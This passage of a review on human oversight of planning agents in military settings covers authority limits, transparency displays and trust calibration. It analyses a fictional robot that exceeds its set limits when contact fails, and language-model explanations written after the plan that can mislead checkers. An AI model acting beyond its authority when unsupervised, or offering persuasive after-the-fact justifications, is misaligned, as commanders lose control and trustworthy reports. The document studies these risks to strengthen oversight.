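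An earlier German experiment, published in 2018, tried a limited form of adjustment in which the agent varied how much it proposed. Eight current and former military helicopter pilots, in crews of two, each flew five simulated missions with three drones. During planning on the ground, the agent normally stayed silent unless it found an error. When a threat appeared on the route, it proposed one change at a time. When the mission's objective changed in flight, it proposed a new helicopter route and new drone tasks together.

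Pilots accepted 13 of the 18 proposals for avoiding a threat and about 90% of the larger packages. They ignored or rejected the few suggestions the agent made during planning on the ground. Some wanted larger proposals for avoiding threats, so that they could correct the route and the drone's task in one step. Pilots also found some proposals hard to understand, especially those about a part of the map that was not on the screen. The high acceptance rates show that pilots found the timing and size of the proposals convenient, but they do not show that the plans were good. The agent was also never allowed to overrule the pilot, so the experiment provides little evidence about the riskier case in which software extends its own authority.

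A cautious rule for that case is to let an agent reduce its authority whenever it is uncertain, but expand its authority only under conditions a person has set beforehand. The operator may get more questions than she expected, but the agent will not take over decisions she thought were hers.

### Nominal and effective authority

A person's nominal authority is the set of decisions the rules entitle her to make, and her effective authority is the share of those decisions she can examine in time to change.

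Suppose an agent proposes a reroute every 20 seconds, each review takes 15 seconds, and other duties fill half the operator's time. In an hour, the agent makes 180 proposals and the operator has 1,800 seconds to review them, which is enough for 120. Under a veto rule, the other 60 go ahead without review, so she effectively controls only two thirds of the reroutes that are nominally under her control.

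If *T* is the time between proposals, *r* is the time a review takes, and *a* is the share of her time that is free, then

share of proposals she can review = *aT* / *r*, up to a maximum of 1

In this example the share is 0.5 × 20 / 15, or about 0.67. To review everything, she would need proposals to arrive no more than once every 30 seconds, reviews to take no more than 10 seconds, or three quarters of her time to be free. Even then, some proposals could take effect without her review, because her other duties come in uninterrupted blocks. If each reroute takes effect after 20 seconds, about three will do so during a one-minute radio call, even if she has no other duties in the next minute.

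Changing the rule from veto to approval would not give her more time. The 60 proposals she could not review would wait in a queue, and the vehicles would stay on routes the agent had proposed changing. After an hour, clearing the backlog would take 15 minutes of uninterrupted work, while new proposals kept arriving. She would be tempted to approve them unread, and the log would then record human approval of proposals that nobody had reviewed.

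Sorting the decisions would help more. Suppose half the reroutes delay a vehicle by less than two minutes, and the unit lets the agent make those by itself. The operator then has 90 proposals an hour to review, which takes 1,350 of her 1,800 seconds. Giving up her nominal authority over small changes lets her actually decide nearly all the large ones. But even a one-minute detour can take a vehicle past an enemy position, so the limit has to cover exposure as well as delay.

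### Command by intent and limits

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of delegation from single decisions to whole tasks. It proposes an alternative to "meaningful human control", a standard often applied to autonomous weapons. Definitions of that standard vary, but they generally require a predictable, well-tested system, clear accountability, and a trained operator who understands what the system is doing and has the time and means to intervene.

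Hepworth and colleagues argue that this kind of supervision depends on a communications link that an enemy will try to break, and that it slows the machine to human speed, so a force that closely supervises its autonomous systems loses much of their benefit. They would instead treat an agent somewhat as many Western armies treat junior commanders under "mission command", in which the commander states the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and the subordinate works out how to achieve the result. Responsibility stays with the commander and the wider military organisation. The researchers accept that the comparison is imperfect, because mission command among people rests on mutual trust, and a machine cannot trust its commander even if the commander has confidence in it.

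One illustration of divided decision authority is a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier during a battle. The robot offers three routes: a fast one in the open, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the partly covered route and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. The robot must report if its exposure rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

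Dust on the track makes the robot easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey. This delay is within its limits, so it only reports the change. Then it meets a fallen tree, and the detour would add 7%. It asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, because the commander's purpose was to save the soldier while keeping under cover. The commander approves the detour after it has begun, and the soldier reaches the field hospital.

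The detour may well have been the right choice, but the commander had told the robot only when to ask, not what to do if it got no answer. The robot therefore gained authority just when nobody could supervise it, and an enemy could cause this deliberately by jamming the radio. The commander could approve the detour only afterward, when there was nothing left to decide. A better order would have allowed the robot, for example, a delay of up to 10% if it lost contact. It would also have specified whether delays accumulate, since the two changes together may have added nearly 10%.

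Critics of AI targeting also start from the fact that people cannot examine every action at machine speed, but they conclude that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control. Witnesses gave this warning on 16 September 2026 at a Washington hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional body, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An officer may approve a target without having had time to check the information behind it, and then be responsible for a decision he made in name only.

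Command by intent partly answers this objection, because the commander exercises judgment earlier, when there is time to think, and no one has to examine every action. Limits set in advance still work only if the commander foresees what will matter and the agent can recognise it. A robot can measure delay and slope fairly well, but it can follow an order to avoid schools only if it can identify which buildings are schools.

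A US strike in February 2026 hit an elementary school in Iran and, according to Iranian state media, killed at least 168 children. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that some congressional Democrats were pressing the Pentagon to say whether AI was partly at fault. Even without an answer, there is good reason to treat movement and the use of force separately when delegating decisions to agents. Setting an agent's intent and limits is a promising way to delegate a supply run or an evacuation, because a commander can express most of what matters as a route, a delay or a level of exposure. It offers much weaker protection when the agent must decide whom to attack.

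### What US policy requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version defines such a weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that standard does not correspond to any one step on the automation scale. A commander might exercise that judgment by approving each target, or by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

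US law leaves similar room for AI. It makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but Lyngaas reports that it sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the process leading to a strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026 that humans, not AI, make lethal decisions. He was describing practice, which can change without a new law.

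The Pentagon revised its unpublished doctrine on choosing targets in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems in which a human initiates actions, and envisages future ones in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

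On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The memorandum requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not specify how the new directive should treat human judgment, but it requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. An agent that acts first and reports afterwards could meet that definition, provided someone could still correct it. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

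The update was due by 3 September. Nearly two weeks later, Oliverio still described the 2023 wording as the rule, so designers should confirm which version is in force. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

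Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has also changed its wording, from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the US phrase, the new wording does not specify what a person must do before a particular weapon fires.

### A sample authority table

National policy will not specify whether a squad's robot may take a detour, so the unit has to decide that itself before it sets out. The table below gives an example for a squad with one armed robot that scouts and carries supplies. A real unit would base its limits on tests, its orders and its rules of engagement.

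The table assigns authority by role, so if the squad leader is wounded, the next in command takes over the same decisions. Any soldier can halt the robot, but only the squad leader can expand what it is allowed to do. Losing contact never gives the robot new permission to fire. An enemy can therefore stop the gun from firing by jamming the radio. But if the robot gained permission to fire when it lost contact, jamming would remove human approval from the decision to shoot.

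| Decision | Normal arrangement | If communications fail | If a person and the agent disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | Robot acts and reports | Robot continues | Any soldier can stop it |
| Changing route within the agreed corridor, adding no more than 5% to the whole journey | Robot acts and reports | Robot continues within the same total limit | Squad leader's route stands |
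| Making a larger route change | Robot acts after the squad leader approves | Robot waits under cover for ten minutes, then returns the way it came if that route is clear | Robot gives its reason; squad leader decides |
| Leaving to recharge | Robot acts unless the squad leader vetoes within 60 seconds | Robot stays until it reaches its agreed battery reserve, then leaves | Squad leader decides |
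| Marking someone as a possible enemy | Robot recommends; a soldier confirms | Robot stores the sighting and later sends it as unconfirmed | Map shows the sighting as disputed until a soldier checks |
| Evacuating a casualty | Robot acts after the squad leader approves the route | Robot continues to the hospital and may add up to 10% to the journey | Medic decides what care is urgent; squad leader decides the route |
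| Firing its weapon | Robot acts only after the squad leader approves that target | Robot does not fire | Robot does not fire; soldiers may use their own weapons under their orders |
| Changing its own authority | Robot may reduce it and report; only the squad leader may extend it | Robot follows this column and gains no other authority | The more restrictive arrangement applies until the squad leader decides |

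## Showing the reasons and uncertainty behind a plan

The right to reject a plan does little good if the planner can't tell a good plan from a bad one. Agent transparency can help her tell the difference, but everything on a display takes time to read, and in some experiments an extra piece of information made people's decisions worse.

### The transparency model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted this information into three levels, adapted from the three parts of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's aims, its current state and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasons and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the results it predicts, including the chance of success and any uncertainty about the predictions. Later experimenters sometimes added uncertainty separately to test its effect.

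Suppose a convoy is carrying fuel along a main road, and the agent recommends switching to another road further east. A display that followed the whole model might contain the following.

| Part of the model | What the planner sees |
|---|---|
| Level 1: aims and actions | Deliver fuel to the forward base by 14:00. Turn onto the east road at the next junction. |
| Level 2: reasons and constraints | A drone reported damage to the bridge on the main road. The trucks are too heavy for the ford beside it. |
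| Level 3: predictions | East road: arrive about 13:45, with a 90% chance of arriving by 14:00. Main road: arrive at 13:20 if the bridge is usable, or after 15:00 if it is not. |
| Uncertainty | The drone saw the bridge through fog. There is a 70% chance that it is unusable. |

Each row could expose a different mistake. If the commander has moved the deadline to 16:00, the planner can see from the first row that the agent is working to the old one. If she knows that engineers have just repaired the bridge, she can see from the second row that the agent lacks this information. Without those rows, she would see only an arrow on a map, which would look the same whether or not the recommendation was sound.

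An operator may not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry might manage with the proposed action and its predicted outcome. They expect extra information to add to the operator's workload, although an agent can offset some of this by calculating predictions the operator would otherwise have to work out.

They didn't expect transparency always to increase trust, since a clear view of an unreliable agent should lower it. They wanted operators to accept the agent's good recommendations and override its bad ones. An operator can therefore fail by accepting a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one, and a display that reduces one kind of error may increase the other.

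### Choosing between two plans

The IMPACT experiments, named after a planning system for unmanned vehicles, put one person in charge of several vehicles of different types. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the operator used the vehicles to defend a base. For each mission, a simulated agent proposed a preferred plan and a second plan, and the operator chose between them.

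In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays of increasing transparency. With more transparent displays, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase.

The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Transparency should be good at exposing this kind of mistake. An operator who sees that the agent chose the fastest vehicle can compare that reason with a message from the commander asking for a quiet approach. The agent's reasons would help her much less if she and the agent were relying on the same wrong report. The increase in trust is also less encouraging than it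 sounds, because the agent was wrong just as often with every display.

In a later IMPACT experiment, 53 students made more correct choices when the display included predictions and uncertainty. Their NASA-TLX workload scores did not change significantly, but they took a few seconds longer to respond. The agent was again right in five out of eight missions, so a student who always accepted its preferred plan would have scored 62.5%. Another student could get the same score by accepting three of the five good plans and rejecting two of the three bad ones, so an overall score can't show how often a student caught the agent's mistakes.

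A few extra seconds per proposal hardly matter to a staff planning tomorrow's operation, but they add up when proposals arrive quickly. The operator in the earlier rerouting example had time to examine 120 proposals an hour. If a fuller display added three seconds to each of her 15-second reviews, she could examine only 100. The display would help overall only if it improved her decisions on those 100 enough to make up for the 20 she could no longer examine.

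Some evidence also suggests that people dislike seeing uncertainty even when it may help them. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, report that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust. A developer who asked planners only which display they preferred might therefore remove uncertainty information that improved their choices. Some loss of trust is appropriate if people had been treating uncertain predictions as facts.

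### Accepting or rejecting a detour

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues found that more information could also do harm. They ran two experiments at the University of Central Florida, each with 60 participants whose average age was about 21. Each participant supervised a simulated convoy of their own vehicle, a drone and a ground robot. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and messages from a commander confirmed hazards or reported that they had cleared. An agent called RoboLeader recommended detours, which the participant accepted or rejected. Participants also had to spot enemies on the vehicles' cameras and answer the commander's questions.

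RoboLeader made 18 recommendations to each participant over three half-hour missions, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Participants could work out the correct route without RoboLeader if they had kept up with the map and the commander's messages.

The researchers gave each participant one of three kinds of message. The first recommended a new route without explaining why. The second added the reason, as in "Recommend revise convoy route due to Potential IED" (a homemade bomb). The third also stated how many hours ago the agent had received the report.

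In one experiment, the map showed hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the other, it showed hazards on both the current route and the proposed detour, and the messages that gave reasons were much longer, covering all these hazards and how much weight the agent had given each one. The table shows the average results per participant.

| Map | Message | Wrong acceptances (of 6) | Wrong rejections (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
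|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | No reasons | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.10 |
| Current route only | Reasons | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.70 |
| Current route only | Reasons and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.70 |
| Both routes | No reasons | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.20 |
| Both routes | Reasons | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.30 |
| Both routes | Reasons and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.40 |

(For the map of the current route, the published errors and totals differ by up to 0.2.)

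When participants could see hazards only on their current route, giving them reasons for the agent's recommendations cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds. Also showing the age of the report undid almost three quarters of that improvement. Eight people accepted all six bad recommendations, and six of them had received no reasons. People given reasons did not take significantly longer to decide. Those given only reasons made fewer mistakes than those who also saw the age of the report, but rated the agent as less trustworthy. This fits the expectation that a good display may lower trust.

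Wright and colleagues count wrong acceptances as a sign of complacency, but accepting a detour was a fairly sensible habit for a busy participant. They had told the participants that the alternative was at least as safe as the original route, so a wrong acceptance meant an unnecessary detour, while a wrong rejection could send the convoy towards a real hazard. This assurance can't explain why the three messages had different effects, since everyone received it, but it may have made wrong acceptances more common overall.

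When hazards on both routes were visible, the type of message made no significant difference to the number of wrong acceptances. Wright and colleagues suggest that the age of the report encouraged complacency here too, but the rise from 0.90 to 1.50 wrong acceptances is weak evidence for this because it could easily be due to chance.

The fuller map coincided with a larger change. In *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, Wright (2016) compared the two experiments and found that people with more information about their surroundings rejected more recommendations, whatever the agent told them about its reasons. They accepted fewer bad detours but turned down three or four times as many good ones. They were more sceptical but not much better at telling good recommendations from bad. They averaged only a little over 13 correct decisions out of 18, while someone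 who accepted every recommendation would have made 12.

The value of that exchange depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Among people who received no reasons, those with the fuller map made 2.25 fewer wrong acceptances and 2.90 more wrong rejections. The fuller map would be better only if a wrong acceptance were at least 1.3 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. Among people who received reasons, it prevented only 0.24 wrong acceptances and added 2.70 wrong rejections, so a wrong acceptance would have to be about 11 times as harmful. These ratios are rough because the two experiments used different people and the task changed. A detour with its own hazards is harder to judge than one the researchers have declared safe.

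### Why the extra information helped in one case and hurt in another

Wright and colleagues think that including the age of a report did harm because it created ambiguity, and people who weren't sure what to make of it deferred to the agent. An hour is a long time for a traffic jam but not for a collapsed bridge, so participants had to work out what the number meant for each hazard while also watching for enemies. Reading time is an unlikely explanation, since the age added only a few characters to the message. The researchers could have tested the ambiguity explanation by giving another group the same information already interpreted, such as "this traffic jam has probably cleared".

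The RoboLeader messages added the age of a report, which is a further detail about the agent's reasons and so belongs to level 2 of the transparency model. The IMPACT displays added predictions and uncertainty. Predictions belong to level 3, and an operator can use them more directly than the age of a report. For example, she can compare a predicted arrival time of 13:45 with a deadline of 14:00, or with the arrival time for another plan. Because the RoboLeader messages contained neither predictions nor uncertainty, those experiments don't show that either causes complacency.

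The choices also differed. IMPACT operators who disliked the preferred plan could compare it with a second one. RoboLeader participants could only take the detour or stay on the original road, and those with the simpler map knew almost nothing about the detour. The agent's reasons probably helped this group most because participants could check a specific claim against the commander's messages. When the map already showed the hazards on both routes, much of the agent's explanation repeated what people could see.

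Mercado's participants also used all three displays, while each RoboLeader participant saw only one kind of message. Someone who has used a fuller display may remember to look for what a sparser one leaves out. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to add one item at a time to the same task and record both kinds of error.

Neither set of experiments put participants under much time pressure to decide. RoboLeader participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a recommendation, but the simulation then paused until they accepted or rejected it, whereas a real convoy would keep moving while the planner read.

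### Explanations from language models

In the RoboLeader experiments, the researchers controlled both the recommendation and the reason given for it. But when a language model writes a plan and then explains it, the explanation is also generated text, and it can be fluent and persuasive without describing what led the model to the plan. The same doubt applies to COA-GPT's explanations of why its plans were feasible.

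Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect people who check an AI's work. Their 162 online participants judged answers that a language model had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it had found. The researchers made 30% of the answers wrong by asking the model for plausible errors. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant, and a third group read a language model's explanation of the answer.

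A perfect checker would have accepted 70% of the answers. People with the whole article accepted 71.5%, those with the paragraphs 64.7%, and those with the explanations 86.5%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%), but people who read explanations were much worse at catching wrong answers.

The averages allow an estimate of how much worse. Let *a* be the share of answers people accepted and *c* the share they judged correctly. Both shares include the good answers they accepted. The difference between them therefore depends only on the wrong answers, which made up 0.3 of the total, and

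share of wrong answers accepted = (*a* − *c* + 0.3) / 0.6

This gives a missed-error rate of about 26% for people with the whole article, 19% for those with the paragraphs and 60% for those with explanations. The explanation group's overall accuracy held up because it also accepted about 98% of the correct answers. Correct judgements took an average of 25 seconds with explanations, 33 with the paragraphs and 46 with the article. Explanations saved eight seconds compared with the paragraphs, but people who read them missed about three times as many errors.

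In the RoboLeader experiment with the simpler map, giving participants reasons cut wrong acceptances by two thirds. One likely cause of the difference is that RoboLeader's participants received short factual reasons and could compare them with the commander's messages, while the people who read a language model's explanation couldn't open the article.

The explanations were also one-sided by design. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually given the model the answer and asked it to justify it. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against presenting a justification as an independent check, but weaker evidence against language model explanations in general. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which presenting arguments for and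 against a claim showed promise in reducing overreliance, but did not eliminate it.

These explanations could not have been the reasons behind the answers, because the model wrote them after seeing the answers. A planning system that asks one model to write a plan and then justify it has the same weakness. Asking for the reasons before the plan would not remove the problem entirely, since the model could still choose a route for a reason it had not given.

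A staff can test whether a stated reason affects a model's recommendation by changing it. If the model recommends the east road and gives a damaged bridge as the reason, the staff can tell it that the bridge is intact and ask again. If the recommendation stays the same, there may be another good reason for that choice, or the bridge may never have affected it. Running the test several times would help to separate a real effect from ordinary variation in the model's output. The test is better suited to developers and staff preparing to use the system, because few planners would have time for it during an operation.

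The experiment's materials were simpler than a military plan, and its participants had little at stake. Officers who must answer for a plan may check it more carefully. However, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on single facts, such as a location. On lists and summaries, which were harder, people who read explanations were less accurate than people who had the whole article. A course of action combines many facts, so it is probably more like a list or summary than a single fact.

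### What a planning display should show

The opening screen should show the aim, the proposed action and the one or two reasons that decided the choice. It should also show the predicted results of the recommended plan beside those of at least one alternative, using the same measures for both. For the fuel convoy, the measures would be the arrival time and the chance of meeting the deadline, plus exposure to the enemy if the planner is worried about ambushes. The display should flag any order or intelligence report that the agent has not taken into account, because such omissions caused the agent's mistakes in the first IMPACT study.

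Some of this can go on the map instead of in text. Chen and colleagues describe displays in which an icon's size shows how soon a vehicle can reach its target, and the icon's opacity shows how capable the vehicle is. Planners would need to learn these conventions before an operation. A soldier walking beside a squad's robot could take in much less than a planner at a desk, so the robot would need a simpler display.

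Uncertainty belongs on the opening screen when it could change the decision. The east road gives the convoy a 90% chance of arriving on time, and the main road gets it there on time only if the bridge is usable. If *p* is the chance that the bridge is unusable, the main road is the better choice for meeting the deadline only when

1 − *p* > 0.9, or *p* < 0.1

The agent's estimate for *p* is 70%. Even if the true figure were 30%, the east road would still be better, so the planner doesn't need to spend time on the fog. If the estimate were 12%, a small error could reverse the choice, and she might send the drone back for another look. The display could state that the main road is better only if the bridge is more than 90% likely to be usable. This would help her more than "70%" alone, which leaves her to work out whether an error in the estimate would change the choice.

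The planner should be able to open the rest on request, including the full list of hazards, the weight the agent gave each one, the plans it rejected, and the original reports with their times. She should also be able to change an assumption and see how the plan changes. When a recommendation relies on a single statement in an order, the display should link to that passage. She needs the full documents when a recommendation combines information from several places, because extracts may leave out a fact that would change her mind.

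A display should never present a model's defence of its own plan as an independent check. It should leave out any probability that nobody has compared with actual results, since a model can generate "90% confident" as easily as any other phrase. It should also leave out raw figures that planners don't know how to interpret. The age of a report is useful on the opening screen only if the display also explains what it means, for example that a patrol seen three hours ago could now be anywhere along the route.

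Developers should test each item by having planners work with and without it, on problems where the agent is sometimes wrong. They should count bad plans accepted and good plans rejected separately, weight each by how much it would harm the operation, and record how long planners take. If an item doesn't improve decisions enough to justify the reading time, developers should move it off the opening screen, even if planners say they like it.

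## Measuring trust and matching it to the agent's reliability

To find out whether a planner's trust in an agent is calibrated, a unit has to compare that trust with the agent's reliability and look at what she does with each recommendation. A planner who likes the agent's display and trusts the agent may still accept its bad plans.

### Three ways to measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people, either with a questionnaire of a dozen or so questions or with a single slider from no trust to complete trust. Researchers usually judge other methods against these ratings because trust is an attitude, and only the person who holds it can report it. But people have to stop working to answer. Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, point out that an interruption can harm the task,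 and that a survey at the end may capture only an overall impression.

Ratings also mean different things to different people. Bales and colleagues had ten students oversee a simulated robot arm that placed blocks with 90% accuracy in some trials and 30% in others. The students moved a slider whenever their trust changed. One student's median rating was 0.21 out of 1 and another's was 0.74, although they saw a similar mix of good and bad placements. A commander who compared two soldiers' ratings couldn't tell whether they trusted the agent differently or just used the scale differently, so comparing one soldier's ratings over time is safer.

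The second method is to record whether people accept, reject or ignore the agent's recommendations. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but it measures reliance, which has other causes besides trust. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 civilians guided aircraft past a danger zone with a software agent's help. The researchers counted accepting a recommendation as trust, and rejecting it, ignoring it or steering the aircraft by hand as no trust. By this measure, participants trusted the agents only 21% of the time, although the agents' false-positive and false-negative rates were 10%. Participants also accepted fewer recommendations in hard missions, which had up to eight aircraft instead of four, but this may be because they had more aircraft to watch and didn't notice some recommendations.

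The third method is to estimate trust partly from physiological signals. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, monitored twelve people with six kinds of sensor, covering the heart, breathing, skin, eyes and brain. The participants reviewed an agent's claims about troop movements in satellite data and rated their trust every 45 seconds. The agent was right 67% of the time in some sessions and 84% in others. A statistical model that combined the sensor readings with participants' behaviour and background accounted for about 64% of the variation in trust ratings on trials not used to fit it.

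The model did worse on people without earlier data, and the researchers concede that nobody could realistically wear all six sensors in the field. A racing heart may also be a sign of workload or fear. And because the researchers fitted the model to slider ratings, it can't measure trust better than the slider does. Both teams' models did worst with people whose ratings swung sharply, and those are the people a commander would most want a warning about. For now, a unit would learn more from a quick trust rating at natural pauses and a log of decisions.

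### Why more trust is not the goal

None of these measures shows whether the agent is reliable enough to justify the trust. In the IMPACT experiments, for example, more detailed displays raised trust in the agent even though it was wrong just as often. To judge whether trust matches reliability, a unit also needs to know which recommendations were right.

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Assume that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to a right decision, and that rejecting a right one leads to a wrong decision.

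| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 68 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 84 |

Someone who accepted everything would make 80 correct decisions, and both operators do slightly better than that. But A's errors are mostly wrong acceptances, while B's are mostly wrong rejections. If a wrong acceptance sends a convoy into an ambush and a wrong rejection delays it by ten minutes, B is a much better operator, even though A probably trusts the agent more.

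An operator should not aim to accept 80 of every 100 recommendations just because the agent is right 80% of the time. An operator who picked those 80 at random would accept about 64 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones. The 20 rejected would include only about 4 wrong ones, so about 68 of the 100 decisions would be correct.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, helps to identify what each operator needs. It separates how well a person tells right recommendations from wrong ones, written *d′*, from how readily she accepts recommendations in general. The formula is

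*d′* = *z*(share of right recommendations accepted) − *z*(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones, which gives 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. B accepts 85% and 20%, which gives 1.04 + 0.84 = 1.88. So B is better at telling them apart but rejects too readily. If the two errors are equally harmful, B could reach about 88 correct decisions just by accepting more. B needs to see the agent's record, especially in the situations where she keeps turning down sound advice.

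A is already doing about as well as A's ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones allows. A warning to be more suspicious would replace some wrong acceptances with at least as many wrong rejections. A needs better evidence, such as the drone report behind a recommendation, and time to read it. These estimates are rough because they depend on only 20 wrong recommendations, so a unit should collect more data before retraining anyone.

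### Trust in language-model planners

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared trust in a conventional planning program, which was always right, with trust in GPT-4o, a language model that got half its plans wrong. Thirty people recruited online judged plans for a robot that moved balls between rooms. Before they learned whether a plan was correct, their trust averaged 5.68 out of 7 for the conventional program and 3.97 for GPT-4o. Correctness affected trust more than any other factor the study tested.

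When GPT-4o's plans came with explanations, participants judged an average of 1.76 out of 2 plans correctly, compared with 1.52 without them. Their trust did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that explanations help people check a plan, because the explanations stated outright whether the plan was right before participants accepted or rejected it, while participants who saw no explanation had to decide without this information.

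In another version, participants picked a step and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Trust at the end of a task was higher with the rewriting than without it (4.45 compared with 3.85), but participants judged slightly fewer plans correctly. Neither difference was statistically significant, but higher trust with less accurate judgment would be a bad combination if a larger experiment confirmed it. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan was a corrected one.

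*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in the work makes people more critical. Its 248 online participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5 for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

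Neither kind of involvement improved calibration. In one task, setting an alarm, editing the plan made calibration significantly worse. Only 3% to 27% of participants, depending on the task and group, had calibrated trust in the plan on the three tasks with flawed plans, compared with 75% to 97% on the three tasks with sound plans. The overall average was about 50%, the score someone would get by trusting all six original plans.

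Those figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because He and colleagues counted trust in any imperfect plan as misplaced. In the credit card task, the agent working alone got the right result 78% of the time despite its flawed plan. The currency exchange task is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them and never succeeded unless someone edited the plan. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, 80% to 89% trusted it.

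User involvement did affect results. Editing plans rescued 10% to 13% of the currency exchanges but made the sound plans worse on average. Controlling each action raised success in planning a trip from no more than 6% to more than 20%, because people could overrule the agent when it chose an unsuitable itinerary. Both also increased workload. Planners who can edit a plan still need some way to notice its errors.

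Developers have since replaced both language models with much stronger ones. Newer planners should make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be harder to spot.

### Rank and timing

All the agents in Gall and Stanton's experiment made errors at the same rate, so a participant with calibrated trust would have relied on them equally. The researchers gave every participant a rank of two stars and paired them with agents that had one, two or three. Some agents looked and sounded human, and others looked like machines. The odds that participants accepted a recommendation were about 1.5 times higher when the human-like agent was their junior. Gall and Stanton had expected people to defer to a human-like agent of higher rank, as soldiers might defer to a senior officer. In hard missions, participants also blamed the senior human-like agent more than the junior one for the team's failures.

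This is weak evidence about rank. After each mission, participants rated whether the agent had been a leader or a follower, and their ratings hardly differed between ranks, so participants may not have taken the stars seriously. The analysis also appears to treat about 8,200 responses as independent, although they came from only 31 people. Those people were civilians recruited through a Facebook advertisement, who have little reason to respond to stars as soldiers do. Participants also accepted more recommendations from human-like agents, which is a further reason not to use an agent's appearance to win acceptance.

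The timing of advice may matter too. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, had 17 people identify targets from a simulated drone in poor light. An AI coloured the marker over each object red or blue to show how it had classified it. One version responded immediately and was right 78% of the time, while the other took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90%. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 50.2% of the time with the fast version and 61.1% with the slow one.

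Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice leads to "blind compliance", while a delay lets people form their own view first. The experiment can't establish this plausible explanation because the two versions also differed in accuracy. Participants had only 2.5 seconds to respond, so some may have answered before the slow advice appeared. The description of the method is also inconsistent, as one passage describes blocks of trials that differed in workload instead of in the AI's speed. The researchers report no trust ratings, so the result is about reliance rather than trust.

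The overall accuracy is less flattering to the slow version. When the AI was right, participants were right 87.1% of the time with fast advice and 90.3% with slow advice. Weighting these figures by how often each version was right gives

fast: 0.78 × 87.1 + 0.22 × 50.2 ≈ 79%

slow: 0.90 × 90.3 + 0.10 × 61.1 ≈ 87%

People using the fast AI were about as accurate as that AI alone, and people using the slow AI were slightly less accurate than that AI alone. A delay that encourages independent thought helps only if people's own judgement is good enough to improve the result.

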